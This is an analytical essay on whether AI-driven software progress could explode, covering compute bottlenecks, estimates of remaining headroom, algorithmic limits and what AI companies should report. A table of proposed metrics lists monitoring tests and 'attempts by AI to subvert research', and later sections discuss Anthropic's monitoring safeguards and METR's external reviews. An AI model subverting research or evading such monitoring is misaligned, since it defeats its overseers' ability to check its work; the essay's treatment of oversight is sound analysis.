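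There is better evidence on how much compute past discoveries took. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on models trained with a single eight-chip machine. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any compute, in many cases because they produce mathematically identical results more efficiently and so can be checked without training a whole model.

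About half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. This share counts every innovation equally, however much it improved training. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the compute required grew 2.5× a year (95% interval: 1.9× to 3.4×).

That growth is slower than that of frontier training compute, which grows 4× to 5× a year. The experiments behind a typical innovation have therefore been shrinking relative to the frontier by roughly 40% to 50% a year, which is the trend Davidson's argument depends on.

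However, the totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests that showed whether an idea worked in larger models. Barnett acknowledges both gaps. Sceptics expect the missing large-scale tests to be the bottleneck, so his study is good evidence that people can find ideas with little compute, but it provides little evidence of how much compute they need to confirm them.

Davidson also notes that an explosion needs only one route around the bottleneck, such as better tools around finished models or better training data. In 2025 he estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software raises effective training compute by at least five OOMs in under a year despite the bottleneck. Anson Ho of Epoch AI disagrees with Davidson's argument and expects strong compute bottlenecks, but in February 2026 he gave about a 15% chance of progress of that size, which is within Davidson's range.

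### Measurements that could settle it

To find the smallest useful experiment, researchers could take improvements known to work at the frontier, test them in models of many sizes, and record the smallest size at which each gain reliably appears. They should express that size as a fraction of the largest training run and repeat the exercise every year. A low but constant fraction gives a company only a one-time increase in the number of experiments it can run, a thousandfold if it can learn from runs a thousandth of frontier size. If the fraction keeps falling, a fixed stock of chips can support more and more useful experiments. Noise limits that number, because detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs.

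How much a compute shortage slows progress depends partly on how often ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. Suppose a company can run 100 large tests a year, each of an idea that has worked in small models. If half of the ideas also work in large models, it finds 50 improvements. If only 5% do, it finds five, and a better supply of ideas won't help unless AI can predict which ones will work. To measure this rate, the company would have to count failures as well as successes. If the rate fell as models grew, that would mean compute was limiting progress more, while a rising rate would mean researchers were getting better at choosing what to test.

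Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software advances come mostly from companies with many chips or repeatedly from the same researchers. If laboratories with few chips invent as much per researcher as those with many, experiment compute probably isn't the main constraint. The count should cover only original methods, since a laboratory can copy a method without repeating the experiments that led to it. Of the 17 innovations attributed to DeepSeek-V3 in Peter Barnett's list, DeepSeek had developed 5 itself, though companies tend to cite their own work. The comparison would also be misleading if the best researchers choose to work at laboratories with many chips.

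Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring how much each group improves the software. Randomising avoids the problem that better researchers usually have bigger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour too, using AI agents to keep costs down. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

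The size of the change matters a lot. The table shows how much research output would rise if labour grew and compute stayed fixed. It uses the same formula as before, with equal weights.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.71 (manufacturing) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 (baseline model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 2.4× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 10× | 35× |

Doubling the staff would raise output by 38% if manufacturing is the right guide and by 47% if the baseline model is. A survey of managers could not detect that difference, and a trial would have to be very large to do so. Multiplying labour by 100 would make it obvious which guide is right, but only AI agents could supply that much labour at a reasonable cost.

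If a hundred times as many agents achieved little more, they might lack good ideas rather than compute. Some of these larger teams would therefore need extra compute as well. If they then achieved much more, compute had been holding them back; otherwise, the agents themselves were the problem.

Trials with small models would also not show whether the improvements work at frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing this takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. The trials should run long enough for teams to change how they work, because if Davidson is right that researchers would reorganise around abundant labour, results from the first few weeks would overstate the bottleneck.

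## How much room is left, and can a trend reveal it?

Even with enough chips for every experiment, software progress would eventually reach a limit. The best-known estimate is that software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs, a trillionfold, before reaching it. That estimate rests on a comparison between AI training and human learning that could be wrong by many OOMs. Past trends can't correct it, because progress looks much the same whether the limit is near or far, until software has covered much of the distance to the nearer limit.

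### The estimate from human learning

People become experts using surprisingly little computation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 10²⁹ FLOP for a projected "GPT-6". The projection assumes that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 would match the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It dates from March 2025 and is not a figure for the GPT-6 models OpenAI has since released.

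If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as the brain to learn. Software would have to improve by 5 OOMs to match human learning. The note adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements beyond human learning, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The range of 4 to 10 comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. They list seven ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

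| Improvement on human learning | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Far more training data for the size of the network | 10–100,000× | 1–5 |
| Spending all the learning time on relevant material | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 |
| Combining and extending the best of human variation | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 |
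| Direct communication between copies | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| All seven | | about 4–14 |

They lowered the top of the range from 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and the list might count some gains twice.

The largest item applies the Chinchilla rule, under which a model should see about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the counterpart of parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second for 30 years, it sees about 10⁹ pieces, and the rule would call for two million times as many. If the rule holds for brains, a smaller network trained on more data could reach the same performance with less computation, 4.5 OOMs less by Tamay Besiroglu's calculation. Evolution could hardly have produced such a network, because an animal would need to live for thousands of years to take in enough data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it is unknown whether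 the rule applies to brains at all.

Their own total is 6 to 16 OOMs. They start from the first AI that can take over all AI research and assume that its developer trains it with 10²⁸ FLOP, 4 OOMs more than the compute of a human lifetime. To allow for error in both numbers, they widen that gap to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs, then add the same 4 to 10. The midpoint of 11 is close to the research note's 12 because the two estimates share most of their reasoning, so one doesn't confirm the other.

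Six OOMs, a millionfold rise in effective compute, would already be a great deal. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess that such a rise might allow a thousand times as many AI researchers, each four times as fast and considerably more capable.

### What the simulation adds

Davidson and Houlden simulated software progress on fixed compute to see how quickly an explosion might use this room. The simulation starts with an AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They drew random values for four inputs.

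| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research effort at the start, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
| Doublings of the pace per doubling of parallel researchers, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median speed-up of 8× is meant to be cautious. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model mostly gave between 10× and 28×.

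Each time software doubles, the simulation multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2 to the power of *p*(1/*r* − 1). It also lowers *r* by a constant amount, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore starts to slow well before the ceiling, at the point where *r* drops below 1. With the median inputs, this happens after a sixth of the headroom, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude.

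A "year of progress" means a tenfold rise in effective compute, roughly the recent annual gain from chips and software combined. In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of progress in a single year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20% and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

The 60% depends very little on the ceiling and mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. Every run has at least 6 OOMs of headroom, so the ceiling never prevents a gain of 3 OOMs. In the simulation, software accounts for half of recent progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Under the assumed range of speed-ups, the immediate speed-up is at least sixfold in about 60% of runs, before the AI has improved itself. Feedback then raises the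 gain in some runs and reduces it in others.

Headroom matters much more for the 20% figure. Ten years of progress takes 10 OOMs, and 40% of the runs have less than that available. In a variant where AI's contribution builds up gradually, the share with at least ten years of progress rises to 32%. That variant starts from earlier software, with 9 to 19 OOMs left, and assumes higher values of *r*.

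So the simulation can't be evidence of how much room is left. It shows what would follow from an assumed range, which the paper calls a massive remaining uncertainty.

### Problems with the anchor

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP equals about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. Nobody can measure this number directly in a brain, because it depends on which events in a neuron count as an operation and how much detail matters. The gap between human learning and the AI shrinks by 2 OOMs if the true figure is a hundred times higher, and grows by the same amount if it is a hundred times lower.

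Even with a correct count, the brain's operations and a chip's wouldn't be comparable, because a synapse and a chip do different things. Davidson and Houlden also note that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, whereas researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to find algorithms that suit those chips. A learning method as good as the brain's might run badly on chips that spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. But chips can also do things the brain can't, such as adjust every parameter in response to an error at the output.

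The AI also learns more than the person does. A large language model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages along with AI research, while an expert learns one profession. If the model learns as much as a thousand people, the fair comparison is with 10²⁷ FLOP, and the gap falls from 4 OOMs to 1. A developer could still save compute by teaching a model less, but that wouldn't make it a better researcher.

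The 10²⁴ FLOP figure for human learning leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped the brain, much as a distilled model's training compute leaves out its teacher's. This omission may not matter much for how far software could improve in principle, because the genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), far less than the parameters of a large model. If such a small starting point makes human learning so efficient, an equally good one could exist for AI, and a developer would only have to find it once. The scale of evolution's search is more relevant to how hard that starting point would be to find. A trillionfold improvement may be possible but too hard for automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips to discover.

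Another problem is that the brain shows only that human-level skill might take less computation, while Davidson and Houlden interpret their OOMs as extra capability from the same training compute. Their interpretation assumes that a learner as efficient as the brain would keep improving if it had 10,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. No person has ever had that much, so human learning provides no evidence on whether it would.

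These doubts suggest a wider range than 6 to 16 OOMs. Every improvement on the list has a minimum of at least 3×, but any of them could be worth nothing on real chips. If all seven were worth nothing, the low end would be 2 OOMs. If none overlapped, the high end would be 20. That range includes both World A, the imaginary world with 2 OOMs of headroom, and World B, which has 6. It still assumes that the estimated gap to human learning is right to within 2 OOMs either way.

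Davidson and Houlden also point out that nobody has seen gains this large, which is another reason for doubt. The largest they cite is a 2-OOM reduction over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. The brain is decent evidence that today's training methods are wasteful, but it gives little support for any particular number of OOMs.

### Why early trends can't locate the ceiling

If theory can't fix the ceiling, one might hope to see progress bending towards it. A simple model shows how long that would take. Let *S* be the number of OOMs that software has gained since some starting date and *K* the headroom on that date. Suppose progress slows in proportion to the headroom used:

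d*S*/d*t* = *g*(1 − *S*/*K*)

The starting pace, *g*, is one OOM (10×) a year, Epoch AI's best guess for recent software progress. If the ceiling is 6 OOMs, the pace falls to five-sixths of *g* after software has gained one OOM, which is 0.83 OOMs, or 6.8×, a year. If the ceiling is 16 OOMs, the pace falls only to fifteen-sixteenths of *g*, or 8.7× a year.

Epoch AI's 80% interval for the current rate runs from 2× to 50× a year, which is too wide to distinguish 6.8× from 8.7×. The starting pace is uncertain too. If it had been 7.7× a year instead of 10×, it would also have fallen to 6.8× after one OOM with a ceiling of 16 OOMs.

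Solving the equation gives the pace after *t* years, which is *g* multiplied by e^(−*gt*/*K*).

| Years since the start | Yearly rate, ceiling of 6 OOMs | Yearly rate, ceiling of 16 OOMs | Share of the 6 OOMs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2× | 7.6× | 28% |
| 5 | 2.7× | 5.4× | 57% |
| 10 | 1.5× | 3.4× | 81% |
| 15 | 1.2× | 2.5× | 92% |

The two rates take about five years to differ by a factor of two, and by then more than half of the smaller headroom is gone. The ratio between them peaks at about 2.2 after nine years. With errors as large as today's, no single year's estimate would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

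Several years of data would be more useful, particularly if one team used the same method throughout. An error that inflated every year's estimate equally would cancel out in comparisons between years, so a steady fall from 10× to 5× to 3× would be informative even if all three figures were too high. But an explosion might not leave several years to collect data. If research went eight times as fast, the progress from the first five years in the table would take less than eight months, and there would be few new models to measure.

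Growing research effort, which the equation leaves out, could hide the slowdown altogether. If the ceiling is 6 OOMs, and growing effort doubled the underlying pace by the time software had gained 3 OOMs and raised it sixfold by 5 OOMs, measured progress would stay at 10× a year until only 1 OOM was left. A sixfold boost is smaller than the median speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from automated research.

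Progress also may not slow in proportion to the headroom used. Davidson and Houlden consider it possible that returns hold steady until software is within one OOM of its ceiling. The ceilings of 6 and 16 OOMs would then produce identical records for the first 5 OOMs. Returns could also worsen far below the ceiling, perhaps because the remaining improvements need experiments that nobody has the chips to run. The slowdown would then be real but would not show where the ceiling is. The NanoGPT speedrun's stall in 2025 was a small-scale example of this kind of slowdown, which looked like a ceiling but wasn't one.

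### Algorithms with proven limits

Computer scientists know the ceiling exactly for some problems, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. A list of *n* items could be in any of *n*! orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can at best halve the orders that remain. Any method therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 8,530 for a thousand items. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces of the list and combines them, needs at most 8,977, so the headroom left by this measure is about 5%.

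Proofs like this make it possible to check whether a trend would have revealed the ceiling. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers. Each family solves one exactly defined problem, and an improvement counts only if the running time grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. About a third of the known families improved in the 1970s, but the share fell to 7% in the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson couldn't tell why. Many algorithms might already have been optimal, the easy ideas might have run out, or researchers might have turned to approximate methods.

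In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, Liu (2021) collected the best proven limit for each algorithm family. The best known algorithm matched the limit in 64% of families and came close in another 15%. The slowdown therefore largely coincided with algorithms reaching their limits, but showing this required a separate body of proofs.

One of the algorithm families finds the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the fewest operations. Early methods took exponential time, but by the early 1980s researchers had a very fast one. Nobody improved on it for the rest of the decade, and in 1991 a proof showed that only constant-factor improvements were possible. Until then, the lack of progress was equally consistent with there being no better method and with nobody having found one yet.

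The families also differ too much for any amount of headroom to be typical. Sherry and Thompson found that just under half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Gains came in large, infrequent jumps, with an average of only 1.44 improvements after a family's first algorithm, so a smooth curve describes them poorly. Gains were also usually larger for larger problems. For finding the nearest neighbour of a point, the improvement was 15× with a hundred data points and about 4 million× with a hundred million.

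No comparable proof exists for AI training. Unlike sorting, "as capable as possible for 10²⁸ FLOP" has no exact definition or correct answer, and both studies left out methods that only approximate an answer. Textbook problems are also probably closer to their limits than newer problems, because researchers have worked on them for decades.

The ceiling for chips is better understood. In its research note, Forethought bases it on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That leaves room for roughly 6.5 OOMs of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this ceiling.

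### A conjectured limit that fell

Some limits in computer science are conjectures. One of the most important concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with up to three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms replace the 2 with a smaller number, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this number can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers have used their conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to derive limits for hundreds of other problems.

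On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms, found by their AI models, that refute it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new running time is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi was surprised, while Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted it for years, felt vindicated.

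The main reason to believe the hypothesis had been that many capable people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. A flat trend in AI software would be the same kind of evidence, but from far fewer years of searching.

The refutation also weakens some of the proven ceilings. Liu counted comparing two sequences, such as strands of DNA, as a solved problem. The best method takes time proportional to the square of the sequences' length, and proofs from 2015 showed that no method could do substantially better if a stronger version of the hypothesis was true. That version has now been refuted too, so the ceiling may still hold, but those proofs no longer support it. Only two of the 113 families relied on that assumption. Many more rely on P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven. Liu counted these problems as optimal even though P ≠ NP would only rule out algorithms whose running time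 is a fixed power of the problem size, and algorithms slower than that but faster than exponential could still exist.

For most problems the limits barely changed. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is consistent with the new algorithms and supports many of the old results with a slightly smaller exponent. One example is finding a round trip that visits every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. The old limit ruled out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*^0.5, while the replacement rules out exponents of *n*^0.49, *n*^0.499 and any other power of *n* below 0.5.

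In at least one case, though, room for improvement did open up. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether *k* changes to the links in a network can split it into separate groups whose members are all connected to each other. Researchers had used the hypothesis to refute a conjecture that some algorithm solves this problem in time less than exponential in *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides such an algorithm. Deriving it from the faster method for 3-SAT required a new way of translating one problem into the other.

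None of this makes 3-SAT faster in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. That number has about 1,800 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. Theoretical improvements are usually more useful than this. When Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for the algorithm families where they could, the gains were nearly as large as the theory implied. But the 3-SAT case shows that headroom can exist in principle without helping on any problem small enough for a computer to handle. Forethought's 12 OOMs are also headroom in principle, and some of them may depend on networks, datasets or searches too large for a fixed stock of chips.

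AI may also help establish ceilings. In November 2026 an internal Claude model proved Valiant's 1979 conjecture. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof passed automated checks in Lean, a computer language for verifying mathematics. The conjecture is about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. The proof shows that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. A similar result for AI training would reveal more about headroom than any trend could, but someone would first have to define the goal of training precisely enough for a proof.

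## What should AI companies report so that outsiders can tell?

Better data could show whether software improvements are getting harder to find, though no trend can identify the limit of software progress. AI companies already have most of this data but publish little of it. The published data mostly measures how much research AI does, which has little bearing on how much improvement remains. The most useful figures would also help competitors the most, so much of the disagreement is about who should see them.

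### The missing data

The first gap in public data is how much compute companies devote to each use. Estimates of OpenAI's experiment compute in 2024 range from a third of its training compute to nine times as much, partly because of differences in what counts as training. Companies could replace these estimates by reporting each year how much compute they used for experiments, final training runs, synthetic data and AI agents.

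Outsiders also can't see how efficient unreleased models are. A company could use its current software to train a model to match last year's score, and report how much compute that took. It would know the compute exactly, and the result would be up to date.

Research effort is the third gap, since headcounts include sales staff and leave out the agents that now do part of the work.

Finally, outsiders need to know which improvements depend on scale. To find out, a company can remove one improvement from its training method, retrain the model and measure how much extra compute it needs to reach the same performance. Academics have had to extrapolate from tiny models, but a company could run this test at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the compute of its largest training run. For each improvement, the three tests together would use only about 1.1% of that run's compute and would show whether the gain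 grows, holds steady or shrinks as scale increases.

These figures are most useful together. Suppose a company's software becomes four times as efficient in each of two years, while its research effort doubles in the first year and quadruples in the second. Although the efficiency trend looks steady, the simple ratio used to estimate *r* has fallen from 2 to 1, so each gain now takes much more work.

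METR saw much of this data at Anthropic, but tests that remove single improvements don't appear in the summary that thezvi reproduces.

### Proposed metrics

The most detailed proposal is by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Their 14 metrics track five kinds of thing.

| What the metrics track | Metrics | Use for estimating headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could do research | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams | None directly |
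| How much research AI does | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI may do without approval | None directly |
| Research inputs | Number and performance of researchers; compute by use; compute's share of research spending | Needed to calculate returns |
| Oversight | Tests of monitoring; misalignment tests; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | None |
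| Software progress | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Measures the rate |

Only the last metric measures software progress directly. Chan and colleagues want companies to report it for both training and inference, and they rate its feasibility as moderate to high. But they leave it off their list of priorities, which focuses on neglected metrics. That makes sense for tracking automation, since researchers already estimate efficiency from public data. But it should be a priority for measuring headroom, because those public estimates disagree widely.

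Two input metrics, how companies divide their compute among uses and what share of their spending goes to compute, would supply much of the data that Whitfill and Wu lacked when they tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report both metrics, among others, to governments in confidence.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presents the conclusions of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It proposes measures of general ability, benchmarks for AI research and signs from inside companies. The benchmarks would cover four levels of research work, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels.

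Most of their signs from inside companies also track automation. Examples include how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how many improvements would merit first authorship for AI. The exception is the compute multiplier, which shows how much less compute a new method needs to reach a fixed training loss. Some companies have begun to measure it.

CSET's version uses training loss, while Chan and colleagues use scores on capability tests. Loss can fail to reflect gains from better data, and test scores can rise because a model was trained for the test. Publishing both would let outsiders compare them. If the compute needed for a fixed score fell much faster than the compute needed for a fixed loss, targeted data and post-training would probably be responsible for most of the progress on the tests.

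*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists data its authors want companies to release. In a note for METR, two of them say companies had published a lot of useful data over the previous six months, including in the technical reports for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6, but could release much more. They are least sure how capability affects algorithmic progress. Automation figures alone aren't enough to estimate this effect, so they would need capability and efficiency figures from the same company over the same period.

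### What companies publish

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code merged per day rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

The value of the extra code depends on what it is for. Eight times as much code would mean eight times as many research results if every result needed a fixed amount of code. But AI makes it worthwhile to do jobs that people would previously have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it without AI. Kwa's calculation assumes that the extra code is equally valuable, but others at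 METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

Surveys have a similar problem. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much more value they create with AI, because asking how much time it saves can give a different answer. A researcher might save a lot of time by using AI to build an interactive dashboard, but the dashboard may not be worth much. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff by asking only about projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4×, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

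According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the later figure of 12× came from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. The interviews Brinsa describes are more informative. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress.

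Anthropic also publishes test results, including for a test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a striking improvement in Claude's ability, but it also shows how much room there was to speed up that code. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for large training runs, so it may have far less room for improvement.

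Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by picking 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asking its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the researchers had all made poor choices at these moments, the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Another Claude model did the grading.

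Anthropic's broader R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic reported that 26% of the work in August was at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, but acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

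An index like this can rise quickly without any change in the rate of software progress if the remaining work is holding research back. In a smaller disclosure in the same article, more relevant to headroom, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July. To calculate that, Anthropic must already sort at least some of its compute by use, so a fuller breakdown should be feasible.

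OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold, which is also a measure of inputs. The share can't have started above 1%, but the growth figure alone doesn't show whether agents now use a few percent of the compute or nearly all of it.

### When does faster research trigger a company's safeguards?

Some company commitments depend on these measurements. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

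METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The private version of the risk report was less confident than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a figure of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

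A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply to such uncertain measurements. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration by October was 1.9×, but Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of test tasks give anything from 1.1× to 2.9×, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on the baseline. METR's figures imply that progress was only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which would put Anthropic below two in October. Yet METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic had apparently passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

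A company could avoid arguing over small differences in its estimate by acting as soon as it can no longer rule out a doubling. Anthropic's private estimate would already have met that test in August. Like any measure of speed, though, this threshold wouldn't show how much room for further progress the company had left.

### Would publishing the data help rivals?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

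Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He said the company was still weighing the trade-off.

The best argument for publishing more is that other researchers might well have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The difference between the two versions of the risk report also shows that withholding details can change the overall message. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

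McCandlish's argument is much stronger for some kinds of data than for others. A list of which improvements work at large scale would save rivals many expensive experiments. A breakdown of training compute could help them decide how to allocate their own. Rivals couldn't learn any methods from a single yearly efficiency figure, though it might encourage them to keep looking by showing that large gains are possible. They would learn even less from the number of researchers. Tests of single improvements are the most sensitive of these data, but they are also the best way to tell how much past progress depended on growing compute.

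### Arrangements that might serve both sides

Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Totals hide each company's figure only if enough companies take part. With two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With more companies, an average could hide a single company pulling ahead, which is the case that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

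Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but their freedom to publish varies. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage of an October 2026 review of a different part of the risk report. It did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But those reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report. METR had much deeper access for its study of acceleration, and redactions removed most of its best evidence. Having a second, independent group examine the same private data would at least show whether the conclusions depend on METR's judgement.

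Evaluators could also publish answers to questions agreed in advance. They might report whether software efficiency grew faster than research effort over the past year, without giving either growth rate. A yes or no would show whether the simple ratio was above 1 and would be of little use to a competitor. The company and the evaluator would first have to agree on how to count effort, since that choice can decide the answer.

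Outsiders could also produce evidence themselves. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its agents. A similar visitor could choose a set of tasks that the company hadn't trained for, then watch the company train small models with last year's software and this year's until they reached the same score on those tasks. The visitor would need to publish only the ratio of the compute used with each year's software. METR's study of acceleration relied on records and interviews, and its staff neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

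### What would change forecasters' minds?

More data may not end the argument. At the CSET workshop, people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could both explain away contrary evidence. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, those expecting rapid progress thought this would speed up the automation of the rest, while those expecting a plateau thought the easy tasks had been automated first.

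Toner and colleagues identify some observations that should count as evidence about how close full automation is. If people keep having to take on new kinds of research work that AI can't do, they are likely to remain necessary. If AI masters each harder benchmark faster than the last, full automation is probably closer. Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall at today's level because none of its measures has started to level off, so a clear leveling off ought to change its view.

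Some forecasters have already revised their views. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi changed his view only slightly, because he had expected something close to what happened.

Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation index and expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and to be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If the index stalls well short of that, people who expect an explosion soon should become less confident. If it rises as he expects but the efficiency of Anthropic's software improves no faster, they should suspect that progress is being held back by limited compute or because new ideas are getting harder to find. Sceptics should be more worried if efficiency gains accelerate while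 the company's experiment compute stays flat. Outsiders can already follow the index, but to tell the last two cases apart they would need figures that Anthropic doesn't publish.
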